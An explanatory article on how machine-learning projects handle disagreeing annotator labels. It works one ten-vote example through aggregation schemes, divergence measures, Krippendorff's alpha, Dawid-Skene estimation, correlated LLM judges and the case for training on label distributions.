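# Aggregated labels or label distributions: learning from human judgements that disagree, and the cost of moving a model to another annotator group

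## From several people's judgements to a training target

In supervised machine learning, a program called a model learns a task from examples that people have already solved. A moderation model learns from comments that people marked as offensive or harmless, and a medical model learns from slides that pathologists graded. These people are called annotators, and each of their judgements is a label. Many projects ask several annotators to label the same item, partly because any one of them may make a mistake. The labels often conflict, and someone then has to decide what the model should learn from those items.

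A project can combine annotators' votes into one aggregated label, such as the majority's choice. It can instead keep the label distribution, or soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. A third option is to keep every vote linked to the annotator and train an annotator-level model, which predicts how a given person or group would judge an item. The choice determines what counts as a correct answer and whose judgement the model will reproduce.

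### One comment, ten votes

Suppose a newspaper reports on a new bus line, and a reader comments, "Wonderful, now the whole estate can come and wreck our park." Ten annotators, five who live on the estate and five who don't, rate how offensive the comment is from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A rating of 3 or more counts as a vote for "offensive".

| Annotator | Group | Rating | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
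| R1 | Resident | 5 | Offensive |
| R2 | Resident | 5 | Offensive |
| R3 | Resident | 4 | Offensive |
| R4 | Resident | 3 | Offensive |
| R5 | Resident | 1 | Not offensive |
| N1 | Non-resident | 4 | Offensive |
| N2 | Non-resident | 3 | Offensive |
| N3 | Non-resident | 2 | Not offensive |
| N4 | Non-resident | 1 | Not offensive |
| N5 | Non-resident | 1 | Not offensive |

Six of the ten votes are for "offensive", so that is the majority label. A unanimous vote would have produced the same label, so the label shows neither how close the vote was nor how strongly anyone held their opinion.

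The mean rating is 2.9, just below the project's threshold of 3, so two ordinary ways of aggregating the same ten ratings lead to opposite verdicts. The mean also hides the spread. It would be about the same if nearly all ten people had chosen 3, but the most common rating is 1 and two people chose 5.

The label distribution is 60% "offensive" and 40% "not offensive", or, on the full scale, 30%, 10%, 20%, 20% and 20% for the ratings 1 to 5. This shows how the ratings were split but not who gave them. Four of the five residents found the comment offensive, but only two of the five non-residents did, so the two groups would have opposite majority labels. Percentages alone also leave out how many people voted, so six out of ten looks the same as 600 out of 1,000.

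Only the table of individual votes keeps all of this, but even the table doesn't show why each person voted as they did. R5, for example, may have read the comment as a joke or clicked the wrong button.

### Training on the votes

A text classifier takes in a comment and returns a probability for each label, say 0.7 for "offensive" and 0.3 for "not offensive". Training compares these probabilities with the target and turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss. An optimisation procedure then nudges the model's internal parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over many examples. For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy:

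H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) · ln q(y)

Here p(y) is the share that the target assigns to label y, q(y) is the model's probability for that label, and the sum runs over all labels. If the target is the majority label, p is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for the alternative, and the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357. The loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "offensive" approaches 1, so this example, taken alone, pushes the model towards certainty that the comment is offensive, even though four people in ten did not find it offensive.

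With the label distribution as the target, the loss is −(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3), or 0.696. Its minimum is 0.673, when the model's probability is exactly 0.6. The losses under the two targets differ most for confident predictions. A predicted probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01 against the majority label and 1.85 against the distribution.

Repeated labelling turns every vote into its own training example, so the comment appears ten times, six times with one label and four times with the other. The average loss over those ten copies equals the cross-entropy against the distribution, so the best prediction is again 0.6. Repeated labelling differs from training on the distribution only when items have unequal numbers of votes, because an item with twenty votes then counts twice as much as an item with ten.

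An annotator-level model also trains on single votes, but its input identifies the annotator who cast each vote. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) write the model's loss as a sum over every pair of annotator and item. If such a model predicted 0.8 for residents and 0.4 for non-residents, its average loss on the ten votes would be 0.587, below 0.673, the lowest loss that a single prediction for everybody can reach. For numerical targets such as the mean rating, squared error usually replaces cross-entropy, so a prediction of 3.4 against a mean of 2.9 gives a loss of 0.25.

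### Distances between label distributions

When the target is a distribution, evaluating a model requires measuring how far its predicted distribution is from the target, not just counting how often its top label is right. The same measure can be used to compare the label distributions of two groups of people.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. Residents split 0.8 to 0.2 and non-residents 0.4 to 0.6, so the distance between the groups is ½ · (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. This means 40% of one group's votes would have to change for the groups to match. The measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

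A gap of 0.4 between two groups of five people is weak evidence that the groups think differently. If every annotator had the same 60% chance of voting "offensive", two groups of five would still differ by two votes or more about a third of the time. This sampling noise shrinks only with more votes. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had 10, 20 and 30 crowd workers label the medical relations expressed in 30 sentences. The overall pattern of labels looked the same with 20 workers as with 30, but different with 10. In further experiments, they found that the pattern was stable with as few as 15 workers, though they expected this minimum to vary with the domain.

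Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence) comes from information theory:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln (p(y) / q(y))

KL divergence is the avoidable part of cross-entropy. In the example, a model that answered 0.7 had a loss of 0.696 against the label distribution. Of that, 0.673 comes from the annotators' own disagreement, which no prediction can remove, and the remaining 0.023 is the KL divergence. For a fixed target, minimising cross-entropy therefore also minimises KL divergence. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) contrasts the classic cross-entropy on single labels with KL divergence on distributions, and the important difference between the two is the target.

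KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the yes-or-no votes, it is 0.335 from residents to non-residents and 0.382 in the opposite direction. It is infinite when q gives zero probability to a label that p contains, which often happens with small groups. Two residents and no non-residents chose the rating 5, so the divergence from residents to non-residents is infinite on the five-point scale. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. For the yes-or-no votes it is 0.086, which is exactly how much lower the annotator-level model's loss was than that of the best single prediction.

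None of these measures takes the order of the ratings into account. If two of the ten annotators changed their rating from 5 to 4, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions would be 0.2, the same as if they had changed it from 5 to 1. Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two changes because it is the smallest average distance that ratings must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.2 points for the first change and 0.8 for the second. For two groups of equal size, one can compute it by sorting each group's ratings, pairing them in order and averaging the gaps. The residents' ratings of 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 and the non-residents' 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 have gaps of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so the distance is 1.4 points.

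A recent competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), chose between these measures on the same basis. It scored predicted label distributions by Wasserstein distance where the labels formed a rating scale, and by Manhattan distance (twice the total variation) elsewhere. Earlier editions had used cross-entropy. In *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) had found that cross-entropy can produce paradoxical results as a score, while Manhattan distance behaved more intuitively, at least with two classes. Under cross-entropy, where lower is better, a perfect prediction for the bus-line comment scores 0.673. A model that gives only 0.6 to a label on which all annotators agreed scores 0.511, although its prediction is far worse. This is a problem when comparing scores across items, but it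 does not make cross-entropy a bad training loss.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Before choosing a target, most projects measure how well their annotators agree. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who label almost everything "not offensive" will agree most of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is what would result if the same votes were assigned to items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values below 0 can come from systematic disagreement or from sampling error. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

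*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a case in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. Their twenty votes contain fourteen zeros and six ones, so two votes drawn at random differ with probability 2 · 14 · 6 / (20 · 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, which is close to zero despite 60% agreement.

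For ratings, the formula weights each mismatch by the squared difference between the two values, so alpha depends on the type of scale assumed. In another of Krippendorff's examples, the same votes from four observers have an alpha of 0.743 if the values are treated as unordered categories and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced points.

A low alpha does not show that the annotators were careless. Meg and Owen differ on items 1, 3, 6 and 9. Owen may have clicked wrongly four times, or the two may have read four ambiguous items differently but with equal care, and alpha would be the same either way. Xu and Jurgens write that agreement measures of this kind "conflate ambiguity with unreliability". Alpha also doesn't depend on who cast each vote, so swapping the votes on each comment among the ten annotators would not change it. A dataset in which residents always oppose non-residents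 can therefore have the same alpha as one in which the dissenters are different people every time.

Lopsided data lower alpha further. Suppose two people label 100 comments as harmless or offensive. They both call 90 harmless and disagree on the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but their alpha is −0.05. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored the coherence of written justifications from 0 to 10. Alpha was −0.043, even though 92% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. The scores barely varied from item to item, so chance alone would have produced about as much agreement. The effect is milder in *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how models reason about relationships between people. On one of its six dimensions, annotators agreed exactly 86% of the time, with an alpha of 0.64.

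High agreement values also need careful interpretation. Aroyo and Welty found that increasingly precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. Their example is a rule from a 2002 annotation project that geographic relations count as static. Under that rule, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in [the nation's capital]" expresses that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on this reading, even if several of them might otherwise have rejected it.

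### How the terms arose

Statistical methods for handling conflicting labels go back to medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate in compiling patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their method assumes that a true answer exists, as did most labelling practice in machine learning. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe that practice as a "longstanding paradigm" of collecting several labels per item, treating disagreement as a sign of poor quality, and averaging it away.

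In 2015, Aroyo and Welty challenged seven "myths" of annotation, the first being that every item has one correct interpretation and the second that disagreement is bad. One of their test sentences reports signs of a type of fibrosis in patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents. Some annotators chose "cause" as the relation between drug and disease, others chose "side effect", and both readings are defensible. Aroyo and Welty stored the vote counts for each sentence instead of a single answer. All thirteen votes for one sentence went to "symptom", while the votes for another were spread over eight options. Disagreement was high on vague sentences and absent on clear ones, so it carried information about the sentence. Aroyo and Welty also claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which a set of labelled medical sentences cannot establish.

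Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed a programme called data perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. In its weak form, a project collects many judgements per item and takes them into account, but may still reduce them to one label. One weak method asks at least twelve annotators and keeps the majority label only if the majority is statistically significant, so an item with a split as close as 6 to 4 would drop out of the data. In the strong form, the project keeps the separate votes and uses them to train or evaluate the model. The border is not perfectly sharp, since Basile and colleagues' text describes repeated labelling, which copies an item once per vote, as the easiest strong method, but their summary table lists it as weak. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*,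 later gave a simpler distinction, in which weak perspectivism only collects and analyses the separate labels, while strong perspectivism also uses them in training or benchmarking.

Basile and colleagues extend the idea beyond matters of taste. They cite agreement scores on kappa, a chance-corrected measure related to alpha, of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischemia in recordings of brain activity. They also concede that the approach requires paying more annotators and using learning methods that standard software does not provide, and that it leaves no single answer key to test a model against.

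A year later, Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, named the phenomenon human label variation and defined it as plausible variation in annotation, distinct from errors such as slips of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. For example, when someone who is asked whether everything is OK replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably take this as a yes or as a no. The definition does not include a test for whether a particular dissenting vote is variation or a mistake, and Plank listed separating the two among the open challenges.

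Researchers have adopted the vocabulary of label variation faster than the practice of learning from it. Plank observed in 2022 that aggregation was still the most common solution, and that most papers introducing methods for learning from variation still evaluated them against single labels. By 2025 the competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues scored systems on both label distributions and individual annotators' votes. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers published from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the single-truth paradigm still prevails. Their review is a thematic reading by committed critics of that paradigm, so it is better evidence for the assumptions researchers make than for how many projects make them.

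### Which target, and whose judgements

Much of this debate concerns whether a model should learn one label, a distribution of labels, or each person's votes. The answer depends on how much of the disagreement is error, and on whether training on distributions or individual votes produces better models in practice.

The other question is whose judgements the target represents, and keeping every vote does not settle it. The full distribution from the five non-residents is still 40% "offensive", which is a poor guide to what people on the estate think of the comment. Munir and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. Fleisig and colleagues point out that workers on Mechanical Turk, a large online marketplace for small tasks, are disproportionately white and young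 for the American population. They add that an annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense, and may understand the context best.

Basile and colleagues ended their proposal on the same point, asking "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?" A model's source group is the people whose votes train it, and its target group is the people whose judgements it should match. If the newspaper trains its filter on non-residents' votes and then uses it to protect residents, the filter may fail the residents even if it has learned the non-residents' judgements accurately.

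## The case for a single aggregated label

A single label is a natural target if every item has one correct answer that annotators sometimes miss. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) express this idea as psychologists and survey researchers do for any imperfect measurement, with each vote equal to the item's true label plus an error. The error may come from the item (a blurred photo), the annotator (no medical training) or the occasion (a tired afternoon). On this view, a 3 to 2 split over whether a mole is malignant comes from the photo and the annotators, and the model should learn the answer that a biopsy would give.

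Combining votes improves accuracy when annotators are right more often than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Suppose five such annotators are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are. All five are right with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.168, exactly four with probability 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3, or 0.360, and exactly three with probability 10 · 0.7³ · 0.3², or 0.309. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 such annotators, it would be right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785. Voting lowers accuracy when independent annotators are wrong more often than right, so five who are each right only 40% of the time produce a correct majority 32% of the time.

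Chew and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume a single correct label for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. They are more doubtful about this assumption for sentiment or toxicity, where people may differ consistently for reasons other than error.

### Weighting annotators by their record

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that this implicitly assumes annotators are independent and equally reliable. When reliability varies, a minority label can be the better choice.

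Suppose both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand. An annotator who is right 90% of the time votes yes, and two who are each right 60% of the time vote no. The 90% annotator is nine times as likely to vote yes when the answer is yes as when it is no, so this vote multiplies the odds for yes by 9. Each no vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The odds for yes are then 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, or a probability of 80%, even though yes lost the vote. It would take six 60% annotators voting no to outweigh the 90% annotator.

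This calculation requires each annotator's accuracy, which a project can't measure without an answer key. Dawid and Skene solved this by estimating the accuracies and the true labels together. In their model, π(k) is the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(l | k) is the probability that annotator j votes l when the true label is k. One annotator's values of θ form a table called a confusion matrix, which can show that someone rarely misses an offensive comment but flags many harmless ones. Dawid and Skene assume that annotators' votes on an item are independent given its true label.

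The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess, usually each item's vote shares, and then alternates between two steps. The expectation step holds the confusion matrices fixed and computes the probability qᵢ(k) that item i has true label k:

qᵢ(k) ∝ π(k) · Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator j's vote on item i, Π multiplies the terms for everyone who voted on that item, and ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results to add up to 1. The case with the 90% annotator is an instance of this formula.

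The maximisation step holds those probabilities fixed and re-estimates the annotators:

θⱼ(l | k) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over the items that j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items that j labelled)

It also sets π(k) to the average of qᵢ(k). Suppose an annotator labelled four comments whose current probabilities of being offensive are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and voted "offensive" on the first and third. The estimated chance that this annotator flags an offensive comment is (0.9 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.57. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure", but Ibrahim and colleagues note that it is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. A poor starting guess can therefore lead to poor labels.

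It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is accurate. The information comes from how often people agree. If two annotators have accuracies a and b on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, and err independently, then

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The 90% annotator therefore agrees with each 60% annotator on 58% of items, while the two 60% annotators agree with each other on 52%. These three rates determine the accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, provided that the annotators are right more often than wrong. Without that condition, the same rates would also fit accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%, with the correct answer to every item reversed.

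Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, tested the method on word meanings, collecting labels from up to 25 crowd workers for each use of 45 English words. This cost less than half as much as the conventional approach of using trained annotators. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on some of these words, but the model assigned a sense to most uses with high certainty. The model estimates this certainty by assuming that annotators' errors are independent, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

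Their paper also works through an example in which two of three annotators choose category 1, but the probability that category 1 is correct is only 0.11. The annotators' records alone would put it at about 0.34, and the rest of the drop comes from category 1 being correct for only 20% of items. An annotator whose votes don't depend on the true answer has no effect on the result, but a biased annotator can still be informative because the model corrects for the bias.

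Later methods change how much the model has to estimate. With five possible labels, each annotator's confusion matrix contains 20 free probabilities, which is a lot to learn from a few dozen votes. The one-coin model replaces them with a single accuracy per annotator. Bayesian versions add prior expectations about the annotators, and spectral methods compute the labels from a table of how similarly people voted on each pair of items. GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", allows for hard items. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), which covers these methods as ways to combine labels from several language models, gives its formula:

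P(correct vote) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88% of the time when β is 2. When β is 0, annotators of any ability are right half the time.

### When annotators make the same mistakes

All of these gains depend on annotators making independent errors. If five annotators always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all miss the same kind of irony, their majority vote is only as accurate as a single annotator, and its accuracy falls from 84% back to 70%. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a milder case from an earlier project, in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names.

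Shared errors can also cause the Dawid-Skene model to give the best annotator the lowest estimated accuracy. If the two 60% annotators copy each other, they agree on every item, and each still agrees with the 90% annotator on 58% of items. The accuracies that fit these agreement rates are 100% for the two who copy and 58% for the 90% annotator.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of language models, which developers often use as judges in place of people. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority vote of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Individually, the models were right on 64% to 72% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the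 time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The Dawid-Skene method did not help either, and its accuracy of 70.7% was slightly below that of the plain majority.

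People did better than models in Kohli's comparison, where ten human votes were worth about four to six independent ones. However, Kohli simulated the human votes by drawing from each item's pooled labels, which leaves out any errors that members of a real panel would share because of their training or background. The answer key is also a majority label, so a model's "error" on a contested item may just be a minority reading.

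Defenders of aggregation can reply that the weights should account for dependence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with two similar judges and a third who behaves differently. A method that assumes independence picks the wrong label in this case, even when given each judge's exact accuracy. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes a method designed to count a group of correlated models as roughly one vote. These corrections are hard to get right. When Kohli weighted judges by their correlations, the weights closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one task but did worse than the plain majority on another.

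### Labels that apply a rule

Sometimes an institution decides what the correct label is. If a newspaper bans comments that insult the people of a named place, its filter needs to find comments that break the ban, whatever the annotators think of them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation prescriptive when annotators apply a written rule and set their own opinions aside, and descriptive when they give their own opinions, as in a survey.

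Under prescriptive guidelines, a disagreement indicates that someone misapplied them or that they have a gap, so the project can correct the label or rewrite the guidelines. In a descriptive dataset, the disagreement may be what the project wanted to record, and a majority vote would discard it. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines let outsiders see and challenge the belief that a dataset encodes.

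They tested the difference by having three groups of 20 annotators label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Annotators who were asked "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" agreed with each other 74% of the time (kappa 0.20). Those given only a short definition of hate speech did no better, agreeing 73% of the time (kappa 0.15). Those given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.78). Detailed guidelines can therefore make people label consistently, though the guidelines may still define hate speech badly.

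The labels must also come from people who are applying the rule. Another method is to ask annotators only about facts, such as whether a dog is large, and have software work out whether it breaks a building's pet policy. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They invented four codes, for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, and had 20 people judge each of 2,000 items per code by each method. The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged violations directly, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on the factual answers also found too many violations.

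Experts can disagree widely even with a detailed rubric. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and had a written description for every point on eight five-point scales. Reliability, measured by intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between the responses themselves), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the scales. Anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts.

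The lowest figure was for how clearly a response stated the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist rated 92% of the responses 2 on this scale, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague rated 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said they gave high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average ratings were 2.1 and 3.8, and the midpoint of about 3 matches neither standard.

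Jafari and colleagues see this as a conflict of values that no measurement can resolve. A defender of prescriptive labels could answer that the rubric evidently allowed both readings, and that whoever commissions the labels could settle the matter by adding a sentence to it. That works for a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, but a rule for the psychiatrists' broader differences is harder to write. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, while another worried about replies so cold that the user would close the chat.

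Averaging more experts' ratings is a weaker reply. The overall reliability was 0.27 for a single psychiatrist's ratings and 0.53 for the average of all three. By the formula that relates these two figures, the average of nine similar psychiatrists' ratings would exceed 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent". That average would be stable, but it could still be a compromise that none of them would use with a patient.

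Revising guidelines before the main round of labelling removes some confusion. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot samples to find missing rules before five people labelled each item. All five chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and the paper reports that the remaining disagreement was concentrated in boundary cases. But the 1% figure is weak evidence of consensus, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 4% of the time.

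### One action, one budget

The newspaper's filter must either publish a comment or hold it back. Defenders of the single label argue that training should therefore give the model one answer to learn, but a project can wait until after training to choose how the filter decides. Balagopalan and colleagues describe systems that report a violation once the share of people who see one passes a chosen threshold. Six of ten annotators found the bus-line comment offensive, so the filter would hold it back with a threshold of 50% and publish it with a threshold of 70%. A project that keeps only the majority label fixes the threshold at 50% before training.

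The argument from cost depends on how the project obtains its label. In the conventional procedure that Passonneau and Carpenter describe, several annotators label a sample until they agree well enough, and one person then labels each item. A budget of 10,000 votes covers 10,000 items this way, but only 1,000 items with ten votes each. Capturing a representative range of opinion is even more expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that it takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item, and they cite a study that recruited 641 people to judge 15 texts. Reducing these votes to a majority label saves no money, because the project must still pay for all of them.

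A single label is also easier to audit and explain, at least when it comes from a rule. An editor can tell a reader which rule a comment broke, and the reader can dispute it. But the label alone doesn't show which rule was applied, and *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record it. The paper proposes that they report the guideline along with the label, which would also help a project find the rules that cause the most trouble.

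### Whose majority it is

Even with independent votes and careful annotators, the majority depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that, across the newspaper's whole readership, 80% of residents and 40% of non-residents find the bus-line comment offensive. On a panel with equal numbers of each, 60% would vote "offensive". If only one annotator in five were a resident, 48% would, and the majority label would become "not offensive". The label changes whenever residents make up less than a quarter of the panel. Collecting more votes from the same mix of people would only make the result more certain.

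Fleisig and colleagues object to aggregation because people are not equally well informed about every item and do not bear the same consequences when a model gets it wrong. They also cite evidence that aggregated labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. Weighting annotators by their record can make these problems worse. If residents of an estate often flag jokes about it that a larger group lets pass, the Dawid-Skene model is likely to treat the residents' votes as false alarms and give them less weight.

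The best reply is to choose the panel deliberately. Fleisig and colleagues describe options ranging from democratic panels, which suit questions about a community's own norms, to expert panels, which suit medical questions. They count lived experience as a form of expertise. One project that Röttger and colleagues cite asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them. The newspaper could likewise recruit only residents, or equal numbers of residents and non-residents, and state its choice when it publishes the dataset. This takes more effort, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that it can burden minority groups who get little in return. Background is only a rough guide to judgement. R5 lives on the estate but found the comment harmless, so a majority vote among residents would still overrule at least one of them.

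## The case for keeping the label distribution

When annotators disagree, taking the majority label discards the minority's votes. Researchers who want to keep the distribution argue that many of those votes are as defensible as the majority's, whereas defenders of the single label treat them as errors or as signs of a gap in the annotation rules.

Plank accepts a single label for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. She objects to aggregating labels for items with several plausible answers, because aggregation allows only one. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), a survey of language and image tasks, gives examples from the LabelMe photograph collection. The official label of one photograph is "street", but all its annotators chose "inside city", and both descriptions fit.

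Better categories would fix that case, but other disagreements remain even with more careful rules. In a dialogue quoted in the survey, one speaker asks another to hook up an engine to a boxcar "and send it to Corning". "It" could be the engine or the boxcar, and the speakers carry on without settling which. The survey also describes a project on parts of speech in which more detailed guidelines did not remove the hard cases. The project showed ten of these words to ten members of a linguistics faculty, who disagreed on eight.

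Uma and colleagues call any single label "purely arbitrary" for judgements such as whether a post is sexist. That is a fair description of a majority label when the annotators were giving their own opinions and others might easily have been chosen. It goes too far when an institution has written a rule and wants it applied, as the newspaper does with its ban on insults.

### What cross-entropy recovers

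A model can learn these shares without any special method, because ordinary cross-entropy already leads to them. Let p(y) be the share of a population that would give an item the label y, and let each vote Y come from a randomly chosen member. If the model outputs the probabilities q, its expected loss on one vote is

E[−ln q(Y)] = −Σ p(y) · ln q(y) = H(p, q)

A model that outputs p itself has an expected loss of H(p, p). The difference between the two is the KL divergence:

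H(p, q) − H(p, p) = Σ p(y) · ln (p(y) / q(y)) = D(p ‖ q)

It remains to show that D is never negative. For any positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Setting x = q(y)/p(y), and summing over the labels that someone in the population would choose, gives

−D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln (q(y) / p(y)) ≤ Σ (q(y) − p(y)) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the p(y) sum to 1 and the q(y) sum to at most 1. D is therefore zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the population's label distribution is the only output that minimizes expected loss.

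Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, prove the same result for whole datasets. They study knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model produces. Training on single labels and training on the true probabilities have the same best solution, provided the student is flexible enough to represent it. A less flexible model that can't tell two comments apart can at best output the average of their distributions.

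The proof requires only one vote per item. Sending each of 10,000 comments to one randomly chosen annotator gives a model the same target as collecting ten votes on each of 1,000 comments. This weakens the argument from cost, because a cheap dataset with one vote per comment contains samples from the label distributions and no majority labels. The annotators must be chosen at random, since a model trained on one person's labels learns that person's judgements. A flexible model may also memorise single votes instead of learning what share of annotators would choose each label. Morad and colleagues point out that an overfitted model often has the lowest loss on a finite set of single labels, whereas the true probabilities minimise the loss on every item separately.

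By the same proof, a model that trains on majority labels should instead output the probability that a majority of the panel chooses each label. If 60% of the population would call a comment offensive, that probability is 68% for a panel of five and 85% for a panel of 25. Adding annotators therefore makes the model more overconfident about what the population thinks. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, derive the size of this effect for a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of each item. Majority labels make its weights too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of annotators.

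### Three ways to train on the same votes

A project that keeps its votes can train on the label distribution, use repeated labelling, or draw one of each item's votes at random every time the item comes up. All three have the same expected objective. Take an item with m votes, y₁ to yₘ, and let p̂(y) be the share of those votes for label y. The loss against the distribution is

−Σ p̂(y) · ln q(y) = (1/m) · Σⱼ −ln q(yⱼ)

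The right-hand side is both the average loss under repeated labelling and the expected loss when each vote has a 1/m chance of being drawn. By linearity of expectation, the equality also holds for the sum over all items, as long as every item has the same total weight. Repeated labelling meets this condition if each copy of an item with m votes has a weight of 1/m. Gradients, the slopes used to adjust the model during optimisation, are also linear in the loss, so their expected values are equal too.

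The gradients do differ in how much they vary. Suppose a yes-or-no model turns a score z into the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On a single vote v, which is 1 for "offensive" and 0 otherwise, the slope of the loss with respect to z is q − v. Against the distribution it is q − p̂, where p̂ is the share of "offensive" votes. A randomly drawn vote has mean p̂ and variance p̂(1 − p̂), so drawing votes leaves the average slope unchanged and adds a variance of

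p̂ · (1 − p̂)

For the bus-line comment, drawing single votes adds a variance of p̂(1 − p̂) = 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24 to the slope. When the model already predicts 0.6, the slope against the distribution is zero, so the model doesn't change. Drawn votes instead produce a slope of −0.4 six times in ten and +0.6 four times in ten. These cancel out on average, but each one moves the model away from the right answer. For a parameter θ inside the model, the extra variance is p̂(1 − p̂) · (∂z/∂θ)², and averaging over a batch of B items divides it by B. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) describes the lower variance of probability targets as following directly from the law of total variance, which splits variance into a part between items and a part within them; training on the distribution removes the part within items.

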